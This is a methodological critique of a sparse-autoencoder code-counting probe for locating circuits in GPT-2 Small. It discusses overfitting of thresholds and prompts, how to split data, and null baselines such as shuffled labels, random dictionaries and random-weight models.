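This head's codes are unrelated to the behaviour, yet on average about 18 of them will be positive-only. A perfect on/off head, which produces one code on every positive prompt and another on every negative prompt, has just one positive-only code. The raw count therefore ranks the uninformative head above the perfect one.

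Dividing by the number of different codes brings the two heads' scores much closer together. The perfect head scores 1/2, or 0.5, and the useless one averages 18.1/46, or about 0.4. The useless head's count has a standard deviation of about 3, so roughly 4% of such heads would have 24 or more positive-only codes and beat the perfect head on the divided score as well. GPT-2 Small has 118 heads outside the accepted indirect-object circuit. If they all behaved like this one, about four of them would outscore the perfect head.

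Dividing also doesn't make scores comparable between heads that have no signal. If such a head has 100 codes that each appear on five prompts, about three of them will be positive-only by chance on average, for a divided score of 0.03. If each code appears on only one prompt, the expected score rises to 0.5, solely because the codes are rarer.

The edge-level version has a related problem. For each pair of heads, it adds up how often the positive-only code combinations occur, so a perfect on/off pair gets the maximum score of 250. But combinations are rarer than single codes, and if two heads vary so much that no combination ever repeats, every combination on a positive prompt is positive-only. That pair also gets 250, whatever the labels are.

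The published rankings agree with circuits that other people found by different methods. Chance alone would not explain this agreement, unless the heads in those circuits tend to have more varied outputs. That is possible, but an appendix to the preprint gives some evidence against it. O'Neill and Bui subtract each head's number of negative-only codes from its number of positive-only codes. With equal numbers of positive and negative prompts, chance produces as many of one as of the other on average, so varied output alone should give a difference near zero. They found that heads with a large positive difference were very likely to belong to the accepted circuit.

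This difference would account for chance better than the raw count does, but the perfect on/off head scores zero on it. Shuffling the labels, which this report discusses later, shows how well a head's actual codes would score by chance.

### Settings tuned on the known answer

In his reply, O'Neill calls a match between the codes and the circuit a "fortunate case". The match is strong evidence only if the researcher kept the known circuit out of the design.

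An automatic search chose the settings for the autoencoder in the forum post. The search aimed for a low reconstruction loss, which depends on neither the labels nor the circuit, so the choice of settings was mostly protected from overfitting to them. The evaluation loss also hardly changed between settings.

The search in the preprint aimed for a high AUC against the accepted circuit. If 100 settings were equally good and their scores differed only through noise, the best score would still be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Based on the spread between runs in the preprint, this would spuriously add 0.04 to the AUC on indirect objects and 0.145 on greater-than, and it could happen even if the SAEs' training and evaluation errors matched perfectly.

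The published scores don't show inflation on that scale, since the tuned and fixed settings do about equally well on both GPT-2 Small tasks. O'Neill and Bui also found that the AUC changed little across dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties on two of the three tasks, so searching over those settings may not have been able to raise the scores much.

The choice of threshold matters more, because it affects tests that look independent. To check that their circuits work, O'Neill and Bui ablate every head outside the circuit and measure how well GPT-2 Small still performs. This test is attractive because it could be run on a behaviour with no known circuit. For the main comparison, however, they used the threshold with the best F1 score against the accepted circuit, so the choice of which heads to keep depended on the known answer.

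In another experiment, O'Neill and Bui used the correct answer even more directly to make their examples. They tested the probe on four small transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, so the true circuit is known exactly. A compiled model does only one task and no prompt can switch its circuit off, so they made the negative examples by editing the activations. They set a component's vector to zero if its weights did something, and added random noise to it if its weights were all zero.

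The probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on all four tasks. But the researchers had used the true circuit to decide what to erase, and the probe then found what they had erased. They acknowledge that good performance should be expected when the corruption is so direct. The experiment still shows that counting codes works when heads switch on and off as cleanly as the method assumes.

### Prompts redesigned until the result looks right

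In the first version of the experiment, O'Neill's best decision tree used six codes to separate the positive prompts perfectly from random web text. But when he decoded the most important code back into an activation, the model's ten most likely next words were all names. The code seemed to mean only that a name should come next, which is true of the positive prompts but rarely of random web text.

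He replaced the web text with sentences containing a third name, which were better negative prompts. He also trained the autoencoder for longer, cut the number of codes, and switched from the residual stream's running total to the separate output of each component. Accuracy fell to 89%. He gave good reasons for the changes and was clearly not chasing a high score.

The trouble is how he judged the new version. He took the codes that mattered most, traced them back through the layers and found that all six layers he ended up with contained a head from the published circuit. He put the odds of this happening by chance at 0.0208%. The calculation assumes that 8 of 24 layers contain a circuit head and asks how often six layers picked at random would all be among the eight:

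C(8,6) / C(24,6) = 28 / 134,596 ≈ 0.000208

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. O'Neill warned that he had simplified a great deal. One simplification that matters a lot is counting all 24 layers, because half are feed-forward layers, which can't contain an attention head. If the method favours attention layers for any reason, the fair comparison is with six picks from the 12 attention layers. The chance is then 28/924, or 3%, about 146 times higher than with all 24 layers. Even this figure is calculated for a single attempt, and he had already discarded one version of the experiment.

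Similar training and evaluation errors don't rule out overfitting here. Each new set of prompts supplies its own training and evaluation examples, made in the same way, so the two errors can match in every round, whether the researcher discards that version or publishes it. The overfitting comes from choosing between versions, which the autoencoder's loss doesn't measure.

O'Neill and Bui went about this more systematically in the preprint. For the greater-than task they compared five kinds of negative prompt:

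- an end year in the century before the start year
- a start year ending in "01", as in earlier work on this circuit
- letters in place of the last two digits of the start year
- unrelated sentences
- copies of the positive form with different random years

The preprint fits five SAEs for each kind of prompt and compares their AUCs. The prompts with impossible end years, which it uses in the rest of its experiments, gave the best AUCs. The comparison is a test of robustness if these prompts were chosen beforehand, but if they were chosen afterwards, it is one more choice made with the results already known.

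They also report changes that made things worse, such as mixing random web text into the SAE's training data or adding a loss term that pushes positive and negative prompts apart. This is useful because readers can only take failed attempts into account if researchers disclose them. When the circuit is unknown, researchers have no AUC to compare and are tempted to keep the prompts that give the most sensible-looking heads.

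The copies are the most important part to check when repeating the comparison. With those prompts the model does the task in both groups, so there is no difference in behaviour for the codes to separate. If the probe still ranks the circuit heads well above the others, its ranking reflects how varied their outputs are, or some other property that doesn't depend on the labels.

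## Splitting the data and reading training against held-out results

The reconstruction error can look good even when a code fits by luck, a threshold has been tuned, or the negative prompts have been rewritten. To detect these problems, a researcher has to set aside some prompts and not use them for any choice, including choices made after the dictionary is finished. Held-out checks were not always routine even for the dictionary. One early report on SAEs, from 2022, gave only training losses for its language-model experiments.

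### Three sets of prompts

The safest procedure divides the prompts into three sets before anyone looks at a result:

1. The fitting set trains the dictionary and does nothing else.
2. The selection set settles everything the researcher chooses by looking at results: when to stop training, the size and sparsity of the dictionary, whether to divide the scores, which codes and heads to keep, and where to put the cut-off.
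3. The judging set gives the numbers to publish. The researcher opens it once, after freezing the dictionary, codes, heads and cut-off.

O'Neill and Bui had 500 prompts per task, so they could have fitted on ten, selected on 240 and evaluated on 250. Smaller sets would lower the code counts. A head can produce at most 120 different codes on 120 positive prompts, so a cut-off chosen with 250 positive prompts would not apply. For greater-than, where they needed all 500 prompts in the read-out, a three-way split would require more prompts. These would be easy to generate from a template, since their greater-than prompts combine seven centuries with up to 97 start years and a list of nouns.

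It is hard to use the judging set only once. If a researcher gets a disappointing result, changes the probe and tests it on the same set again, that set has become a second selection set, and the next version of the probe needs new prompts. It helps to write down beforehand which metric will be used to judge the probe and what value would count as failure.

When the number of prompts is fixed, a larger selection set makes the selection more stable but leaves less data for evaluating it. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this trade-off in a related task, choosing SAE features that change when a prompt is reworded. They had 15 rewordings of each prompt. With three used for selection, the feature sets selected from different splits had an overlap of only 0.39 (the shared features divided by all the features in either set). With ten, the overlap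 rose to 0.65. But the reliability of the resulting scores was highest, at 0.80, with five rewordings for selection and ten for evaluation, and it fell to 0.68 with ten for selection and five for evaluation.

### Splitting by prompt, name or template

The data should be split by whole prompts or larger units. Each prompt gives 144 head vectors, all computed from the same words. Holding out 20% of the vectors at random would leave practically every prompt with vectors in both sets. The "held-out" error would then measure how well the dictionary fills in the missing heads of its own training prompts.

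Splitting by token leaks almost as badly. With the same 20% rule, the chance that all the tokens in a 15-token prompt fall on the same side of the split is 0.8¹⁵ + 0.2¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

Pairs of prompts can also leak information between the training and held-out sets, because each activation in GPT-2 Small depends only on the current token and the ones before it. The Elon and Sam prompt and its negative version begin with the same words, so their activations are identical at every token up to the comma, and those activations go into both averages. A positive prompt and the negative made from it therefore belong in the same set.

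The same goes for near duplicates. In a second experiment, on safety prompts, Mei and Ma grouped exact and near duplicates before splitting, and kept all rewordings of a prompt on the same side of the split. Duplicates are common in machine-written prompts. When Mei and Ma used GPT-5.4 to write 1,000 short prompts for their main experiment, they rejected 106 others as duplicates.

However, prompts from a single template are nearly all very similar, so a split by prompt tests only whether a result carries over to new fillings of the same template. A split by name or topic is stricter because the names or topics in the judging set have not appeared before, and a split by template is stricter still. The right split depends on the claim. A split by prompt is enough to support the claim that a code marks the indirect-object task in sentences like these, but the claim that it marks the task in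 general requires a split by template.

### Five measurements to compare

Explained variance is the obvious place to start, but the usual version can mislead when 144 heads share one dictionary. Much of the variation among the vectors may simply be differences between heads. If those differences made up 90% of the total, a dictionary that stored one typical output per head would score 0.90 while capturing nothing about the prompts. It is better to compute the measure within each head h:

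EVₕ = 1 − Σₚ ‖xₕₚ − x̂ₕₚ‖² / Σₚ ‖xₕₚ − x̄ₕ‖²

Here xₕₚ is the head's vector on prompt p, x̂ₕₚ is its reconstruction, and x̄ₕ is the head's average vector over the set. A lower score on held-out prompts than on fitting prompts means either that the dictionary has stored particular examples or that the held-out prompts are of a different kind. Refitting on more prompts of the original kind helps distinguish the two, because it should close the gap only if the dictionary had stored particular examples.

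The number of codes in use shows whether new prompts use the same entries as the fitted ones. The comparison must use equal numbers of prompts, because a head can use at most ten codes on ten prompts but many more on 490. If fitted prompts use many entries that new prompts hardly ever use, those entries probably store examples.

Counting an entry as "in use" because it wins once is too generous. Baker and Li (2025) found in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* that 99.3% of their baseline SAE's features came up at least once in a million tokens, but 75.4% came up less than a tenth as often as they would if the SAE used all features equally. They therefore report the share of features below a tenth, and below half, of the equal-use rate. For the GPT-2 Small probe, 72,000 codes spread evenly over 200 entries would give 360 uses each, so the lower threshold is 36 uses.

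A third measurement is the share of held-out prompts on which a head produces a code that was rare in training, such as one it produced on at most one fitting prompt. Some rare codes are normal in a head with varied outputs. To estimate the normal share, the researcher can leave out each fitting prompt in turn and count how often its code appears on at most one of the others. A held-out share well above that level suggests the encoder is scattering unfamiliar vectors over entries meant for something else.

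Label separation needs the labels. For a fixed set of selected codes C belonging to one head, it is

separation = share of positive prompts with a code in C − share of negative prompts with a code in C.

The second share is zero for positive-only codes on the selection set because the researcher chose them for that. The judging set gives the first fair estimate of both shares. If results are worse there than on the selection set while the other measurements stay steady, this suggests that some codes were selected by chance.

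The researcher can also rank the heads again on the judging set and compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). A low value means the head list depends on the particular prompts. A high value is weaker evidence than it looks, because heads with varied outputs will probably have varied outputs on new prompts too, and keep their high rank even if their codes have nothing to do with the labels.

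### A collapse that the reconstruction hides

In the invented results below, a researcher fits a dictionary on 100 prompts, selects codes on 200 and evaluates them on another 200. Half the prompts in each set are positive. The "top head" is the one that ranks first on the selection set.

| Measurement | Fitting | Selection | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance within heads, average | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
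| Top head: different codes per 100 prompts | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Top head: prompts with a code that is rare in training | 43% | 44% | 42% |
| Top head: positive-only codes, counted afresh | – | 25 | 24 |
| Top head: positive prompts with a selected code | – | 31% | 12% |
| Top head: negative prompts with a selected code | – | 0% | 11% |
| Top head: label separation | – | 31 points | 1 point |
| All heads: rank correlation with the selection set | – | – | 0.91 |

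The top three rows show no sign of overfitting. The dictionary fits held-out prompts as well as training prompts, and the top head uses about as many codes as before, with no excess of rare ones. The head still ranks high, and a fresh count gives almost as many positive-only codes as the first.

They are mostly different codes, though. The 25 codes the researcher selected now appear on 12% of positive prompts and 11% of negative ones. With 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so the one-point difference is indistinguishable from zero. If the codes had been associated with the behaviour, the two shares might have been 28% and 2%.

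Freezing the codes before opening the judging set reveals the problem. Someone who repeated the whole count on new prompts and compared only totals and rankings would have called this a successful replication. So when a paper reports a ranking that agrees from one batch of prompts to the next, it should also report the separation achieved by fixed codes.

The pattern of gaps between training and held-out results also shows what to fix. Here explained variance held up, so the researcher can keep the dictionary and should look for codes that recur, or accept that the head has none. If explained variance had fallen too, the codes on the judging set would come from an encoder working outside its range, and the separation would be weak evidence about the head until the researcher had a better dictionary.

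### What equal reconstruction error establishes

In his reply about overfitting, O'Neill treated similar training and evaluation error as enough to rule it out, because the autoencoder never uses the labels. Similar errors are good evidence that the dictionary has not simply memorized its training examples and will describe new prompts from the same source about as well.

Training and held-out error can be equal but high, as with a dictionary that explains 20% of the variance on both sets. A low error doesn't show that the language model learned anything either. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs on randomly initialised transformers get reconstruction metrics similar to those on trained ones in many settings.

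Comparing training and held-out error can't test the selection of positive-only codes, because neither error depends on the labels. Swapping the labels of half the prompts after fitting the dictionary would leave both errors unchanged, but it could completely change the list of positive-only codes.

It can't reveal a confound either, since a random split puts the same confound, such as the third name in the negative prompts, into every set.

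Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to an SAE's codes. In a near-tie, such as positive C of the toy head, a tiny change in the input can alter the code but barely affect the reconstruction. Recording the gap between the two strongest entries on fitted and held-out prompts would show how common near-ties are. A researcher can also rebuild each vector from its strongest entry alone and recompute explained variance, which tests the part of the dictionary that the probe uses.

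### Why more prompts made the ranking worse

These measurements could help explain why the AUC in O'Neill and Bui fell on both GPT-2 Small tasks, but not on docstring, when the SAE was trained on more than about ten prompts.

One explanation is that the ten-prompt dictionary stores examples and that this helps the probe. On a new prompt, a head whose output depends heavily on content would match none of the stored examples well, so its codes would scatter, which raises the count of positive-only codes. Circuit heads may be the heads whose outputs depend most on content. A dictionary fitted on more prompts would describe those outputs properly with fewer codes, and the count would no longer help identify circuit heads.

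Alternatively, the dictionary may become crowded, because more prompts bring more names, nouns and years for its 200 entries to cover. Entries that once distinguished positive from negative prompts may instead represent content that both kinds share. O'Neill and Bui suggest a similar explanation for another experiment, in which adding random web text to the training data lowered the AUC on indirect objects.

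Crowding would explain why the docstring task doesn't have the same problem. The small transformer for that task has 32 heads, so 200 entries amount to about six per head, compared with 1.4 per head for GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. If stored examples were the only cause, the docstring task should suffer too, because its dictionary has even more room to store them. But the two models and tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence for crowding.

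The amount of training may also be responsible. If each of the 500 passes processes all the vectors in one batch, the SAE gets 500 updates whether it trains on ten prompts or 250, and it may fit the larger set less well. With small batches, the number of updates grows with the data. In both cases, the experiment changes more than the amount of data.

Chance could explain part of the fall, especially on the greater-than task, where the AUC varied most between runs. But it is a less likely explanation for the decline as a whole, which O'Neill and Bui call clear and find on two tasks.

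The simple baseline compares each head's average output on positive and negative prompts. Its AUC rose with more examples on the two tasks where the probe's AUC fell. The extra prompts must therefore contain useful information about the circuit, which the probe loses somewhere between the dictionary and the count.

A researcher could fit dictionaries on 10, 20, 50, 100 and 250 prompts, with several random draws of each size, and should count every dictionary's codes on the same further set of prompts, none of which were used to train any of them. Two variations would then help most to distinguish the explanations. One is to use a larger dictionary of 900 entries, which gives GPT-2 Small the same six entries per head as docstring. The other is to train until the error on the selection set stops falling.

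| Cause of the fall | Reconstruction gap with 10 prompts | AUC at 250 prompts with 900 entries | AUC at 250 prompts after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | Large, and closes with more prompts | Still low | Still low |
| Crowded dictionary | May be small | Recovers | Still low |
| Too little training | May be small | Still low | Recovers |

O'Neill and Bui tried dictionaries of up to 2,048 entries, but by default they trained on ten prompts, where crowding should matter least. If stored examples are the cause, the ranking should also be worse when the researcher counts codes on the fitted prompts than on the same number of new ones. That would be a problem for the method, because its ranking would depend on the dictionary fitting new prompts badly.

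Only the greater-than task needed all 500 prompts for counting codes, which O'Neill and Bui attribute to the number of possible years.

The paper's exploratory analysis suggests another possibility. A separate SAE trained on greater-than prompts had activations that separated almost perfectly by century and only loosely by year, although the year matters more for the task. If some codes in the main experiment also mark centuries, a code for a century missing from the negative prompts would look positive-only. With ten negative prompts drawn from seven centuries, each century has a (6/7)¹⁰ chance of being absent, or about 21%, so on average 1.5 of the seven would be missing. With 250 negative prompts, the chance of a missing century is practically zero.

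To test this, the researcher could draw ten positive and ten negative prompts, with each start century appearing equally often in both groups, and count again. If the AUC rises to nearly its value with 500 prompts, the imbalance caused the low AUC. If it stays low, it becomes more likely that the prompts need to cover the individual years.

### Leaving out a whole kind of prompt

To test whether codes depend on wording that all the prompts share, the researcher has to leave out a whole group of prompts at the selection stage, because a random split can't show this. Mei and Ma show how much difference leaving out a group makes, using 27 existing SAEs on eight language models.

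The researchers applied six kinds of transformation to 1,000 prompts, such as adding an irrelevant sentence or wrapping the request in a format. Each kind had five versions, which they call operators, with three texts per operator. For each prompt, they looked for SAE features whose activation changed under at least four of the five operators, with at least 80% of those changes in the same direction. They kept the features with the largest changes, up to 20, then froze the list and the directions and tested both on other texts.

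| Features and test | Share of responses in the expected direction |
|---|---|
| Selected features, new texts from the same operators | 0.952 |
| Selected features, one operator left out; features had to respond to all four others | 0.894 |
| Selected features, one operator left out; features had to respond to three of the four others | 0.848 |
| Random features from the same pool, new texts from the same operators | 0.758 |

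The features held up well on new texts and less well on an operator that played no part in selection. Random features reach most of the 0.952 without any careful selection, so the selected features have an advantage of about 19 points. Leaving out an operator cuts that advantage to 14 or 9 points if random features would do equally well in that test, which the table doesn't establish. The drop from 0.952 to 0.848 could therefore be half of the gain from selection.

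Even a held-out operator belongs to a familiar kind of transformation. In their safety experiment, Mei and Ma went further and used features selected for one kind of transformation to explain the effects of another. They measured how much of the change in a safety classifier's score came from the selected features. Features selected for the matching transformation accounted for 43% of the change on Gemma 3 4B and 56% on Llama 3.1 8B. Features selected for a different transformation accounted for 33% and 44%, so about three quarters of the matching features' effect was not specific to the transformation.

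The rule of selecting only features whose change recurs is worth borrowing. In the safety experiment, selecting features by the size of the change alone lowered the share of responses in the expected direction from 0.88 to 0.82 on Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.79 on Llama, so requiring recurrence had filtered out some chance results. A discrete-code probe could likewise ignore any code that appears on only one or two positive prompts, since such codes are often positive-only by chance. With five templates, it could require a code to appear on positive prompts from at least four.

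For the GPT-2 Small tasks, a researcher could hold out natural groups of examples. On the indirect-object task, these could be some of the names, then a differently worded sentence. On greater-than, the first group to hold out is a century, because that separate SAE responded so strongly to the century. On docstring, it would be a set of argument names.

A failure on a new template may occur because the dictionary describes the new wording badly or because the selected codes were tied to the old wording. To find out which, the researcher can add prompts from the new template to the dictionary's fitting set, keep them out of selection, and select codes again with the new dictionary. If the separation returns on the new template, the dictionary was the problem. This makes the test less strict, so the report should say that the dictionary was trained on text of that kind.

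When there are only a few groups, researchers can hold out each one in turn. The uncertainty then depends more on the number of groups than on the number of prompts. For example, a thousand prompts from one new template are still a single test of whether the codes carry over to new templates.

### Choosing the test on pilot runs

A researcher can overfit the evaluation as well as the probe. Label separation can be defined in many ways, as can the threshold for rare codes and the choice of template to leave out, and some of these choices will make the result look better than it should. Baker and Li follow the rule that nobody should choose a test using the data it will run on. They set the strength of one loss term on single-seed pilot runs, separate from the 13 seeds they used for testing. They registered their metrics and main comparisons in advance, and they label as exploratory the comparisons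 they designed after seeing earlier results.

A researcher can also use pilot runs to estimate how many repeats a comparison needs. Suppose the goal is to detect a difference of 0.03 in AUC between two versions of the probe, with that difference equal to twice its standard error. Each version then needs about 2 × (s / 0.015)² runs, where s is the standard deviation across runs. With the spread that O'Neill and Bui report, that is about 30 runs per version on greater-than and three on indirect objects. At 15 seconds a run, the 60 greater-than runs take about 15 minutes.

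Three runs per configuration are too few for a convincing test, however small the spread. Baker and Li compare two configurations by shuffling their results between two groups and counting how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With n runs per configuration, the smallest possible p-value is 2 / C(2n, n), which is 0.1 for three runs and 0.008 for five. They chose 13 runs per configuration because that is the fewest that can give a result at five standard deviations. For a ten-prompt probe, each run should also draw a new set of ten prompts, because 13 seeds on the same ten prompts would measure only the variation in training.

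## Comparing the codes with shuffled labels, random dictionaries and untrained models

Even if thirty runs of a probe all give an AUC of 0.85, they don't show how much of that score the method would reach without a real feature to find. Any head with varied outputs gets a high code count, a large dictionary nearly always has some entry that fits the labels fairly well, and even a network with random weights responds differently to different words. To measure these effects with a null baseline, the researcher destroys what the probe is supposed to detect, reruns the same procedure and compares the results.

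| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The model, the dictionary and every code | The link between codes and labels | The codes separate the labels better than luck would |
| Random dictionary | The model, the prompts and the labels | What the dictionary learned from activations | Learning the dictionary makes a difference |
| Random-weight model | The architecture, the prompts, the labels and the method | Everything the model learned | The result depends on the model's training |
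| Knockoff features | The correlations among features | Any information about the label that a feature adds to the others | This particular feature adds information |
| Raw activations or neurons | The model, the prompts and the labels | Nothing; the researcher just leaves out the learned codes | The codes find something that a cheaper method misses |

Strictly speaking, the last row is a rival method and not a null, because raw activations contain real information about the behaviour.

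### Shuffling the labels

The label-shuffling test goes as follows:

1. Compute every head's code on every prompt, leaving out the prompts that trained the dictionary.
2. Run the whole read-out with the true labels and record T₀, the highest score of any head.
3. For each matched pair of prompts, toss a coin to decide whether the two prompts swap labels.
4. Run the whole read-out on the new labels and record the highest score again.
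5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times to get T₁ to T_B.
6. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffles that scored T₀ or more) / (B + 1).

If the researcher used the labels to choose a cut-off, or to decide whether to divide the scores, the program must make that choice again for each shuffle. Otherwise only the true labels benefit from the tuning.

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the true labelling as one of the possible shuffles, so p is never zero. Twenty shuffles are enough for a p-value below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out for a related test. A thousand take very little compute here, because neither the model nor the dictionary has to run again.

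The test keeps the highest score from each shuffle because the probe searches 144 heads. If each head had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass, and if the heads were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 99.9%. The test therefore compares every head with the highest scores from the shuffles, which show how well the best of the 144 heads can score by luck.

With very few prompts, comparing the codes with shuffled labels can't give a convincing result. The toy head's three pairs allow eight ways of assigning the labels, and six of them give at least one positive-only code, so p = 0.75. Five pairs allow 32 ways, so p can't go below 0.03 however well the codes fit.

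### Why the shuffle has to respect the pairs

If each pair of prompts has its own names, a head that responds to names may give both prompts in a pair a code that no other prompt gets. With the true labels, that code appears on one positive and one negative prompt, so it is not positive-only, and swapping the labels within the pair doesn't change this. But if the researcher assigns 250 positive and 250 negative labels at random without regard to pairs, both prompts become positive about a quarter of the time, which makes the code positive-only. A head with 40 such codes would gain about ten positive-only codes from this shuffle alone. These extra codes raise the shuffled-label baseline and can hide a real effect.

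Free shuffling can also make the test too easy to pass. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for SAE features of Qwen3-1.7B that mark philosophical talk. They compared the model's answers to introspective questions with its answers to practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Across all features, the largest difference in average activation between the two groups was 31.55. When they regrouped the answers at random 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

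The answers came from only 40 prompts, with 100 answers to each, and the researchers shuffled the answers one by one. The true grouping puts all the soup recipes on the same side, but this shuffle spreads them over both groups, so whatever is peculiar to soup mostly cancels out. A fair shuffle would keep all the answers to a prompt together. The true difference is 22 times the shuffled average and may well survive this change, but the reported p-value of under 0.005 was calculated as if thousands of related answers were independent.

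### The choice of score changes the null

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked their features by a standardised score, dividing each difference by the spread of the differences across all features. They couldn't use this score for the shuffle test because random labels make all the differences small, and their spread too. Dividing by such a small spread makes the largest difference look extreme. The standardised maximum was larger with random labels than with the true ones, so they tested the raw difference instead.

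The feature with the largest raw difference was only 15th in their ranking. The test therefore shows that some feature separates the groups, but doesn't by itself show that the top-ranked feature does. However, the top-ranked feature's raw difference of 11.87 is also far above the 95% interval of the shuffled maxima (0.60 to 3.34).

The softmax in O'Neill and Bui's method has a similar fault, because each head's value depends on all the others. A head whose code count is ten higher than every other head's gets a value above 0.99, whether the labels are real or shuffled. The test should therefore use the counts instead of the softmax values.

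Even with counts, the heads with the most varied outputs determine the threshold. The hypothetical head whose codes had nothing to do with the labels still averaged 18 positive-only codes. If all 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit behaved like that, the highest count among them would reach 29 in roughly one shuffle in twenty. A perfect on/off head has a count of one, so it could never pass.

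The researcher can fix this by first comparing each head with its own shuffles. This means converting each head's score into its own p-value, doing the same within every shuffle, and then keeping the smallest p-value across heads instead of the highest score. The on/off head now does extremely well, because its count drops to zero in practically every shuffle. This test needs more shuffles than the original, at least 2,900, because a head has to reach a p-value of about 0.05/144, or 0.00035.

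Shuffling also provides a baseline for the published AUC. The researcher keeps the codes, shuffles the labels, ranks the heads and computes the AUC against the accepted circuit. A random ranking would average 0.5, but heads with varied outputs still rank highest when the labels are shuffled. If circuit heads tend to have varied outputs, the shuffled AUC might average, for example, 0.75. The labels would then account for only about 0.10 of the 0.853 that O'Neill and Bui report on indirect objects. The shuffled AUC is probably the most informative number to add to their results, and it would take minutes to compute.

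A small p-value doesn't rule out a confound such as the third name in the negative prompts, because the shuffle breaks the link between the codes and that name too.

### Random dictionaries

Label shuffling takes the dictionary for granted. To find out whether learning it achieved anything, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama-3-8B (layer 16), and trained three handicapped versions on the same data:

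- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide which inputs activate an entry stay random, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They then scored all the versions on the measures that researchers usually cite as evidence for SAEs. For interpretability, the language model GPT-4o-mini describes an entry based on the texts that activate it most, and a second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the entry. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best entry predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and tests whether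 the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

The random baselines came close on all three. The best of them scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures come from different baselines, and no single one matched the trained SAE throughout. The table gives the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

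| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing result is the most damaging. Guessing scores 0.5, and the trained dictionary improves on that by 0.22, while a dictionary of purely random directions improves on it by 0.19. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, some are bound to correlate with any concept. When the classifier could use five entries, the trained SAE's lead grew from 0.03 to 0.05.

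The editing result is weaker evidence than it looks. The score averages two things, whether the target answer changed and whether the other answers stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above that. On Llama, one frozen version explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. We can therefore infer little about either dictionary from a near tie at that layer.

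The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE on editing, but it isn't very random. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with such a feature, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, so some of this baseline's performance may come from learning.

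The paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Over the three layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. The experiment does show that a respectable score on these measures is poor evidence that an SAE has found features, because a largely random dictionary can get one too.

These results leave open whether the trained SAEs found real features. A measure that hardly distinguishes trained SAEs from random dictionaries can't show that the SAEs failed, either, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. Their tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, give more direct evidence. For real models, they recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, with several seeds, and comparing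 the SAE with the baselines on each measure separately.

The frozen-encoder version suits a discrete-code probe best, because the encoder determines which coefficient is largest and therefore the code. With GPT-2 Small, this requires no training. The researcher subtracts the average activation, draws 200 random directions, and gives each activation the index of the direction it has the largest dot product with. Similar vectors will often share an index, so even these codes carry some information. If their AUC is also near 0.85 over many random draws, the ranking doesn't depend on anything the dictionary learned from its ten prompts.

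### Models with random weights

A random dictionary is still applied to a trained model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes randomising the model as well. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for how many it tested.

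The paper's counterpart to the dead salmon is a BERT model with random weights whose activations appeared to encode sentiment. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and took the main directions of variation in each layer. Several of these directions correlated with the sentiment label at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations, as it would have removed the apparent brain activity in the salmon.

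It would not remove the other finding, that the classifier succeeds on new sentences, because that effect is real. The mistake is comparing the classifier's accuracy with chance.

The right baseline for a trained model is a set of networks with random weights. The researcher draws B sets of random weights for the same architecture, runs the complete method on each, and computes the p-value with the same formula as for shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that for probing classifiers this test eliminates some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects substantially smaller. For instance, if a probe had 70% accuracy on the trained model and averaged 60% on random networks, training would account for ten percentage points, not the twenty suggested by a comparison with 50% chance.

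To apply this to the ten-prompt probe, a researcher would randomise GPT-2 Small's weights, record new activations, and fit a new dictionary to the same ten prompts. The name Andrej changes the output of many heads in a random network too, so this baseline can reveal a confound in the wording that shuffled labels would miss. It can also reveal effects of a head's layer. If heads in later layers score higher in any transformer, and the accepted circuit is mostly in later layers, the AUC will be above 0.5 even for random weights.

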